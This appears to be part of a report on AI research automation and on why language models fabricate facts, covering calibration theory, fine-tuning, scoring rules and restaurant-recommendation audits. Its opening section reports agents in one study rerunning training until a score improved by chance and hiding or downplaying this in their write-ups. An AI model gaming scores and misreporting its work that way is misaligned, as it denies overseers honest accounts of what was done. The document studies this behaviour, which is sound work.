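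This task falls between tasks with a checker and tasks without one. Each attempt produces a number that can be compared with the paper's, but the number is noisy and takes hours of computing to produce. Checking thousands of attempts would take too much computing, so the task lacks one of the conditions that make practice possible. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during pretraining still fell short of its results, which suggests that they struggle with carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

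The two studies also differed in how honest the agents were. CRUX found no significant reward hacking, and its agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the data contradicted them. In InnovationEval, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats. The difference may be because the agents in InnovationEval had a score to raise, though two small studies can't establish that.

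A result in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) favours Anthropic's side. On eight open-ended AI research problems, the model under test designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. By this measure, progress sped up in December 2025, from doubling every 14 months to doubling every three, but Sherburn found no acceleration in the final scores. People set the problems and the scoring, so the test covers choosing experiments but not choosing what to study.

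*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in October 2025, concluded that AI performance lagged on hard-to-check tasks, even though it drew mainly on experts who thought that scaling up current models could be enough to automate most mental work. The view is therefore not confined to people who doubt that AI will advance quickly. Most of the experts also saw a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. The discoveries of 2026 have made that judgement out of date for mathematics, but the studies by CRUX and Epoch suggest that it still held for AI research well into 2026.

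More recent models have not closed the gap in everyday professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs (*Our latest work*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of combined benchmark scores.

Neither side treats the present gap as permanent. In a separate note, Narayanan accepts that models may soon overcome the weaknesses that CRUX found. He expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

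## Why models invent answers when nothing checks them

A model that lacks a fact will often invent one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to text that contradicts the user's request or the model's own earlier sentences. The invented birthdays are fabrications, meaning specific claims that a model presents as fact without any basis. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each encourage fabrication in different ways.

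### Facts that no pattern predicts

Much of what a model learns in pretraining follows patterns. After reading enough English, it can spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's date of birth can't work it out. But it has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it writes one.

Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, in which the model accepts a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that wrote only true statements would do well on this test, because it would give them high probabilities and false ones low probabilities. Conversely, a model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones will make errors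 when it writes them:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could plausibly write. For one person's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is less than 0.01. If the model has no information about the date, it sorts half of the statements wrongly, so err must be close to 1.

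The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often those pieces occur. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities.

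How much a model fabricates depends on how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. If we remove one statement at random, there is a two-in-ten chance that the other nine don't mention that person. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 20 per cent, therefore estimates how often the next birthday in similar text will belong to someone new. A calibrated model gives dates for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

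The bound doesn't mean that the model gets the two obituary birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised both. Facts seen once only serve to estimate how many it has missed. In full, with probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) and *N* the number of statements. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 100 million statements, a perfectly calibrated model would fabricate at least 18 per cent of the time. With one million statements the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent, and with ten the formula guarantees nothing.

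Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Despite its title, the result doesn't apply to every finished system. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates. Such a program would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, so pretraining doesn't produce it, but later training could bring a model closer to it.

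In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and fabrication. They also acknowledge that models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although publications usually appear many times online. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, so the rarity of facts can't fully explain fabrication.

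The assumption that facts are random also fits some cases better than others. A noodle bar's opening hours may appear on only one web page, but most noodle bars open for lunch, so a guess is much more likely to be right than a guess at someone's birthday, which has a one in 365 chance. A wrong guess about opening hours will also be harder to spot.

### How correct human answers can teach fabrication

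John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a 2023 talk how supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers can teach a model to make things up. In one of his examples, reported by The Decoder, a training question asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the answer given is "Solo". This teaches the model to answer from what it knows if it learned about the film in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to give a title it doesn't know.

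The written answer is correct whether or not the model knows it, and the person who wrote it usually can't tell what the model knows. The same answer can therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on a larger model's answers, because the larger model knows more.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using trivia questions and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 12 times and treated the questions it mostly got wrong as unfamiliar. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same questions, with different labels for each copy.

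The first copy was trained on the true answer to every question. On new questions, it gave more wrong answers as the subjects became less familiar, and it hardly ever said "I don't know". The second was trained on true answers to the familiar questions and "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones, and it said "I don't know" when a new question was unfamiliar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it said "I don't know" about as often on familiar subjects as on unfamiliar ones.

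The first copy learned to invent answers even though every label it saw was true. Kang and colleagues argue that when a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It then makes the same kind of blind guess on other unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice version, they arranged for the answer to every unfamiliar training question to be B or C. The model then drifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was.

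Fine-tuning also affects how much detail a model gives, even when it gets the details wrong. A model fine-tuned on detailed biographies wrongly described Edith Wilson, the wife of Woodrow Wilson, as the wife of Lyndon Johnson and a former seamstress from Philadelphia. A model fine-tuned on short answers wrote only that she was a former first lady.

Human labels can cause fabrication, and collecting more of them won't necessarily help, because the labels have to match what the particular model knows. To match them, Kang and colleagues needed both the correct answers and a dozen attempts by the model at each question. The effect may also depend on how long the training lasts. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced fabrication at first and only later increased it.

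Ratings can cause a similar problem. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data happened to be correct, the reward model scored unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were wrong. A language model trained against it would earn rewards for making things up. Schulman had a related worry that people often lack the information to check a claim and so approve "what's convincing, what sounds right".

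Human feedback has reduced some kinds of false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can presumably recognise many of these without looking them up, but they can't tell whether a stranger's birthday is correct without checking it.

### Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right.

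GRPO, the training method that compares answers within a group, discourages abstaining when "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guesses five times and writes "I don't know" three times, and one guess happens to be right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38, so training makes "I don't know" less likely, along with the four wrong guesses.

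Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks that developers use to compare models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains fabrications can get 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

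When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent and its error rate to 76.7 per cent. About 9 per cent of the additional answers were right, close to the 10 per cent guess above.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that models still invent answers because developers choose models by their accuracy scores. That is plausible, but accuracy scores can't be the only influence. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, which shows that a developer can accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

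### What reasoning training does to refusals

Practice on checkable problems does reduce some errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. Reasoning helped because the answer could be worked out from the question itself, so more reasoning can't recover someone's birthday in the same way.

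Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how models respond to questions that have no answer. They used a language model to remove or blur information in competition problems. One original problem gives the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 after one number has been erased. The altered version omits the starting number, so several answers are possible. After ordinary training with a checker, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

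Shi and colleagues trained four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know, but rewarded only correct solutions. Refusals fell in all four, though the models hadn't been very cautious to begin with. For example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

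Larger models also guess a lot. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if it judged that the two disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty for errors.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
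|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Gemini gave the most correct answers, but when it didn't have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, while Claude declined about half the time. All four models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so this kind of training doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Developers have since replaced all four, and the newer models may behave differently.

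The safeguard works without an answer key because a model that makes up a date will often make up a different one when asked again. It prevented between a third and two thirds of the errors. It can't detect an error that the model repeats, and every model also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed remedy is an old one from school examinations. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

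c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain, but a model that is 95 per cent sure should answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
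|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high. They would add these penalties to existing benchmarks, because developers pay little attention to separate tests for fabrication.

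Stating the rules to the same four models helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. All four models also abstained more as the penalty increased, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. The models could follow the instruction to be careful, but their estimates of how often they were right were much too high.

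### Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

The same scoring can serve as a training reward. Suppose that in the GRPO example a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, which is the penalty rule for a threshold of 0.75 on a different scale. The lucky guess now has an advantage of +1.44, each "I don't know" +0.83 and each wrong guess −0.98, so training encourages abstaining instead of suppressing it.

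Kang and colleagues tested two reward schemes on trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first also deducted 3 points for abstaining, and the model guessed more often as the questions became less familiar. The second did not penalise abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above 60 per cent confidence, and the model abstained more often as the questions became less familiar.

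Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for refusing to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8 per cent after ordinary training. Two of the other models improved about as much. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the training set.

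The habit also seemed to spread beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9 to 99 per cent. But all the answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to spot unanswerable factual questions or to refuse factual questions in general. Zhang, Li and colleagues list needless "I don't know" replies as a separate fault.

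Accuracy also fell a little. The same model's score on grade-school problems dropped from 90 to 85 per cent. When half the training problems were unanswerable, another model's average on answerable ones dropped from about 55 to 45 per cent.

A reward for abstaining could also interfere with learning. With a threshold of 0.75, a model would score better by declining the problems it solves about half the time, which are the most useful ones for GRPO. If it declined them, it would stop producing the successes it needs to learn from. Shi and colleagues avoided this by giving no reward for refusing a problem that had an answer. A developer could also apply the penalty only to factual questions, where more attempts won't produce a fact the model lacks.

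Another approach has the model state its confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracts (q − 1)² from its score if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. On average, the model loses least when *q* equals its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60 per cent, a stated confidence of 0.6 loses 0.24 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 loses 0.4. This gives a user more information than a refusal would, but it doesn't by itself stop fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that invented every answer and gave each one zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

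All of these rewards depend on questions whose answers somebody already knows. The scorer has to recognise an error to deduct 3 points for it, and nobody can judge a confidence of 0.6 without establishing how often such answers are right. Shi and colleagues had no answers to look up for their altered problems, but they had to know which ones were unanswerable. Two of them checked a sample by hand and found that about 13 per cent of the alterations had failed, for example because the problem could still be solved.

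Developers can train models to be cautious on trivia and mathematics and hope that the caution carries over to questions nobody has checked, such as ones about local restaurants. This caution is most likely to help when the model can tell that it doesn't know the answer. A model that learned a noodle bar's old opening hours may be 95 per cent sure of them, so a rule to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure won't stop it from giving them.

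## Local facts and recommendations

Someone who asks "Where should I eat near here tonight?" needs the name of a restaurant that exists, is close enough and is open. They also need a fair description of it and some reason to think they will enjoy it. Each of these depends on different evidence, so a reply can get some right and others wrong.

### The parts of a recommendation

| Part of the answer | What settles it | What longer reasoning can add |
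|---|---|---|
| Does the restaurant exist, and is it near? | A current register or map, and the diner's location | The distance between two known addresses |
| Is it open tonight, with a free table? | Its hours, its booking system or a phone call | Whether those hours cover the planned meal |
| What are the food and the room like? | A visit, or reports from people who went | A fair summary of those reports |
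| Does it suit this diner? | The diner's own judgement | A match between the diner's stated wishes and the restaurant's known features |

A model can't work out the evidence in the middle column by reasoning longer, just as it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Once it has the records, part of the task becomes an ordinary reasoning problem with a checkable answer.

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) built problems of this kind for *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*. In one, a model receives the opening hours of several restaurants and has to list those open on Wednesday for the whole time from 2 pm to 6.30 pm. A second model extracts the names from the reply, and a program compares them with the correct list. Most of the eight models tested averaged between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 across eight kinds of travel question when given only the records and the question.

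Models scored substantially lower when the same problem came up during a conversation, where they tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. In one example, a user wanted the last train that would arrive before sunset. The prompt gave sunset as 7.57 pm, but the model put it at 9.20 pm and then recommended a train arriving at 9.27 pm. So a model can invent a fact even when the prompt contains the correct one. Kartáč and colleagues consider models that reason at length before replying the obvious remedy, but too slow and expensive for this kind of conversation.

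### Restaurants that match no record

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) measured how often models recommend restaurants that don't seem to exist. The study covered 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each neighbourhood was tested with 320 user profiles, one for every combination of five income bands, eight age groups, two sexes and four relationships to the area, from resident to tourist. Five models answered for every profile in two versions of the test, for a total of nearly a million queries.

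In the open version, the prompt gave the neighbourhood, a radius of 5 kilometres and the profile, and asked for exactly ten restaurant names and nothing else. On average, 31.1 per cent of the names matched no real venue in the area. The rate was lower for newer models, falling from 35.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 24.3 per cent for its GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The fifth model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

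The prompt required ten names and didn't give models the option of saying they knew fewer, so these rates apply to that situation. A chatbot allowed to give a shorter list might invent fewer names.

The rate was higher in neighbourhoods where restaurants had fewer visits and fewer reviews on Yelp. In New York it was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several of the outer neighbourhoods. This fits the earlier explanation of fabrication, since a model has probably read less about places that few people write about.

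### How to tell whether a restaurant is real

Chen and colleagues compared each name with a database of food venues that they had obtained in 2024 from SafeGraph and Foursquare, two suppliers of location data. Software converted every name into a list of numbers, so that similar names had similar lists. A name counted as real if at least one venue in the database met both of these conditions:

name similarity ≥ 0.9 and exp(−d/5) ≥ 0.135

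Here *d* is the venue's distance in kilometres from the centre of the neighbourhood. The second condition allows a distance of about 10 kilometres, twice the radius in the prompt. A name with no match counted as a fabrication.

This rule can err in both directions. It accepts a real restaurant 9 kilometres away, which is too far for the request, and one that has closed since 2024. But it also treats a real restaurant as invented if the database lacks it or lists it under a very different name. If *h* is the true share of invented names and *c* is the share of the real ones that the database contains, then, leaving aside false matches,

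measured rate = 1 − c(1 − h).

Suppose that 20 per cent of the names a model gives are invented and the database contains 85 per cent of the real ones. The measured rate of invented names would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32 per cent, because real names missing from the database would be counted as invented. An incomplete database could therefore account for a good part of the published figure.

To test for this, Chen and colleagues added Yelp listings they had collected in April 2026. The neighbourhood rates before and after had a correlation of 0.986, so the neighbourhoods with the most apparent fabrication stayed the same. This is good evidence for the geographical pattern but little evidence of how high the true rates are, because the correlation would have been perfect even if adding the listings had lowered every neighbourhood's rate by ten points.

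Fabrication was higher in richer neighbourhoods and in those where more people walk to work, after allowing for the other factors, but this result may still come from gaps in the records. Chen and colleagues suggest that such areas have more small, private places that residents know well but that are rarely mentioned online. Models may have little information about these places, but databases may also omit them, so some of the "invented" names could be real.

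The rate also counts each name only once per neighbourhood. Suppose a model's 320 replies contain 60 different names, of which 20 are invented, so the rate is 33 per cent. If each real name appears 70 times and each invented one 20 times, only 400 of the 3,200 recommendations are invented, or 12.5 per cent. Real restaurants probably do recur more often, because a famous place suits many profiles. If so, the share of invented recommendations a typical user sees would be lower than the headline rate.

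The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures, since all five models were tested against the same database. The results may understate the improvement in newer models, because these are more likely to have information about restaurants that opened after 2024.

### Searching the web and choosing from a list

When Chen and colleagues turned on web search for GPT-6 Luna, its fabrication rate fell significantly in only two of the five cities. Neighbourhoods with high rates without search mostly had high rates with it too. The 2024 database makes this result hard to interpret, because a real restaurant that opened in 2025 could be counted as a fabrication. Still, search must have fallen well short of fixing the problem unless the database was missing a great many new restaurants.

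In the second version of the test, the prompt listed the names and addresses of 100 real venues, chosen at random from those within 5 kilometres, and the model had to pick ten. The fabrication rate fell to 0.0 per cent. This is the simplest form of grounding, and it required no retraining or human ratings.

Of the listed venues, 41.5 per cent appeared in none of a model's 320 replies for a neighbourhood. Random choice would have picked each venue about 32 times on average and almost certainly missed none. All five models omitted 18.8 per cent of the venues, compared with an expected 2.0 per cent if each model's omissions had been independent of the others'.

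Any recommender has to leave out some restaurants, so the important question is how the models chose. Of the features tested, the number of Yelp reviews best predicted whether a restaurant was recommended. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reviews (on a logarithmic scale) went with 39 per cent higher odds of a recommendation, compared with 2 per cent for the same increase in average rating. The models' choices thus seem to be more closely related to how much a restaurant is reviewed than to how highly it is rated, though all the features together explained little of the variation.

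Chen and colleagues conclude that the omissions come from the models' preferences and would persist even with complete information, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. The list gave only names and addresses, with no menus, prices, ratings or reviews. A model could judge quality only from its training data or the sound of a name, so it would naturally favour places that appeared in that data. A list with recent reviews might produce a different selection, but this experiment can't show how different.

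### Training a model on the map

Developers could try to teach a model local geography instead of supplying records with each question. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) first tested models' existing geographic knowledge. They used OpenStreetMap and Foursquare data on places, roads and land uses to create 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city. In one, the model has to pick which is a point of interest in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. A language model had made up the café, and a check against the records confirmed that it didn't exist.

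On the Beijing questions, the best of 20 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 50.3 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below chance. The models tested in several cities generally did better on New York than on Beijing or London, and performance was lower still in less prominent regions. All 20 models are now old, but the newer ones in the restaurant audit were similarly uneven across neighbourhoods.

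Many of the errors were omissions, in which a model chose "none of the other options" although one of the places was real. Wang, Feng and colleagues take this to mean that lack of knowledge is the main problem. When they added the option "Cannot determine", models that used it often fell in the rankings, because only correct answers earned credit. Their benchmark penalises caution, as do most of the tests in the previous section.

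Wang, Feng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a method that needs each example answer marked only as desirable or undesirable. They set β, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour, to 0.1 for questions about whether a place exists, 0.3 for how places relate to one another and 0.5 for attributes such as the length of a road. Accuracy on the version with the "Cannot determine" option rose from 35.1 to 48.6 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

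The trained model still got more than half the answers wrong. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 69.2 to 63.8 per cent. The questions didn't cover opening times, which change much more often than a library's location. A model trained on such facts would need retraining whenever they changed, whereas a developer can correct a database record without changing the model.

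### Inventing the diner

An assistant with a perfect list of restaurants would still need to know about the person eating, and models make up facts about users too. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) describes a user who mentions that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing and have a cat that knocked over some coffee. From this, a model may conclude that the user lives in a minimalist flat, prefers nature trips to city tours and is probably single.

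Their test, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes but reveals only three facts to the model, which then performs six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or planning a weekend in an unfamiliar city. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four groups:

- grounded, which repeat what the user said;
- reasonable, which take one common-sense step from it;
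- stereotyped, which rely on the user's occupation or background;
- fabricated, which have no basis at all.

Across 12 models, an average of 41.6 per cent of claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The rate ranged from 35.1 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 48.7 per cent for the worst, Qwen3-8B. The average was 38.7 per cent for the weekend itinerary, the task closest to recommending a restaurant. The average was lowest for the gift (27.0 per cent), which a model could base on a stated hobby, and highest for a description of the user's home (57.8 per cent).

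These percentages measure whether claims had support, so a lucky guess about a user still counts as unsupported. Some tasks also push the model to invent details. For example, three casual remarks are not enough for a convincing letter of recommendation, though a model could say so and ask for more. The judge seems fairly reliable, since a person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its verdicts agreed with it about support in 95 per cent of cases.

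When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge rejected only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences. The models therefore made inferences much more reliably when that was the explicit task than when they were writing an itinerary.

Guesses can also build up in an assistant's memory. In a small trial with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's store of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions required models to keep earlier entries, which inflated the totals, but an assistant that remembers a guess like this could base recommendations on it for months.

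The restaurant audit found signs of the same pattern. Given identical lists, the models recommended restaurants to the richest profiles where customers spent 116.8 per cent more per transaction than at those recommended to the poorest. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than residents on the same income. Some of this may be useful, because people with more money can afford to spend more. But when Chen and colleagues gave every profile the same budget of $35 to $45 a head, depending on the city, GPT-4o-mini still chose places that cost $13.30 more for the richest than for the poorest. The profile gave only the user's income, from which the model guessed their tastes.

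An assistant can avoid most of these guesses by asking. "Do you eat meat?" and "How much do you want to spend?" take the diner a few seconds to answer, and no outside rater could answer them.

### Travellers sent to places that don't exist

In Peru, two tourists set out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" with a vivid machine-written description of it. They had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road when a local guide stopped them. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, the guide told the BBC that the name combined two places unrelated to the description. The canyon was made up, and checking a map would have shown this.

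Two other travellers used ChatGPT to plan a sunset walk up a mountain in Japan. The mountain was real, but ChatGPT gave the wrong hours for the ropeway, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. They could not have caught the error by checking a map. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes this case and one from Tasmania in which the false information was on a business's own website.

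A tour company published an article about the seven best hot springs in Tasmania, including one at Weldborough, a remote village that has never had any. The company had outsourced its marketing to a firm that used AI, and the owner said some posts had gone online by mistake without the usual review. Visitors kept coming to look for the springs, including a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour.

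A false listing can also come from people. In September 2026, more than ten coaches arrived in the Romanian village of Jurilovca for a fish soup festival that was not taking place that year. The mayor then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the festival was on that weekend, according to Tescan's *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026). But the error seems to have started with travel agencies. They had advertised the festival since early summer, on several dates, without asking the municipality that organises it, according to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026). When the village objected, some agencies cited the internet and AI as proof.

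A model with web search could well have found those advertisements and repeated them accurately, so grounding answers in records helps only if the records are right. A model can check whether several pages agree, but their agreement means very little if they all copied the same advertisement. The differing dates were a clue that something was wrong, and a phone call to the municipality would have settled the matter.

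These cases reached the news because they were unusual or funny, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen. Minor errors, such as sending someone to a noodle bar that has closed, rarely get reported.

### Which parts need human labels

To give correct answers about whether a restaurant exists and when it opens, models mostly need access to good records rather than more human-labelled data. In the restaurant audit, supplying a list removed invented names without any rater. People or businesses still have to create and maintain such records.

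Labels can help teach a model to recognise errors. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined replies from the assistant of Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants and other local services. People annotated 2,000 replies, and a language model then applied the same criteria to a larger set. Of 9,391 replies, 33 per cent contained an invented merchant or product, or details that conflicted with the merchant's real information. The sample may not represent all of Meituan's traffic, and a model made most of the judgements. But the rate is much higher than the zero in the restaurant audit, perhaps because the audit checked only names and would have missed errors such as wrong prices.

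In this work, people defined what counted as an error, and the merchant's information determined whether a particular price was wrong. A company could use the resulting detector as a training reward if it kept the merchants' information up to date.

Checking whether a restaurant has a free table tonight is harder, because no stored record is recent enough. An assistant can try to book a table, and the restaurant's reply shows whether one is free. Assistants have begun to make such requests, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are having difficulty managing automated reservation requests from personal AI assistants. One request for one diner is a reasonable check, but a training run that relied on this check would fill restaurants' books with false bookings.

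Someone has to eat the food to report what it is like. A customer who had the broth last week can say that it was salty, even if they write badly, but a rater at a desk can't. The customer's report is human data, but it differs from the ratings that developers usually buy. Developers could pay more people to eat out to get this information, but hiring more desk raters wouldn't produce it.

Whether a restaurant suits a diner depends on the diner's taste, and a platform can observe some of their reactions. Zeng and colleagues used records of what Meituan's users did after seeing a recommendation. Users clicked on or ordered 23.1 per cent of the roughly 4.2 million items displayed. Nobody had to label these reactions, and each came from the person the recommendation was meant for. But a click comes before the meal, so it shows that a restaurant looked appealing, not that the diner enjoyed it.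 The dataset also treats every item that a user saw and didn't click as uninteresting, although some users may have stopped reading after the first suggestion.

Niu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *AskNearby*, combine several of these sources in an assistant for neighbourhood questions. It extracts the location and the purpose from a question, retrieves nearby places from a map database, and searches posts by residents. For unprompted recommendations, it scores each item as

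score = f_sem^α · f_dist^β · f_pop^γ

where f_sem measures how well the place fits the user's usual haunts, f_dist is higher for closer places and f_pop measures how popular the place is. The exponents set the weight of each factor, and Niu and colleagues start them all at 1.

Suppose a new restaurant scores 0.9 for fit and 0.9 for distance but only 0.1 for popularity, because few people have been there. Its total is 0.081. A well-known place with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.225 and ranks higher, although it fits the user less well and is further away. Lowering γ enough would reverse the order. No record can determine the right value of γ, since it depends on how adventurous the diner is. If the designer provides a control, the diner can see and adjust γ. This is harder to do with a preference that a language model has learned from its training text.

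### Stale and machine-written reviews

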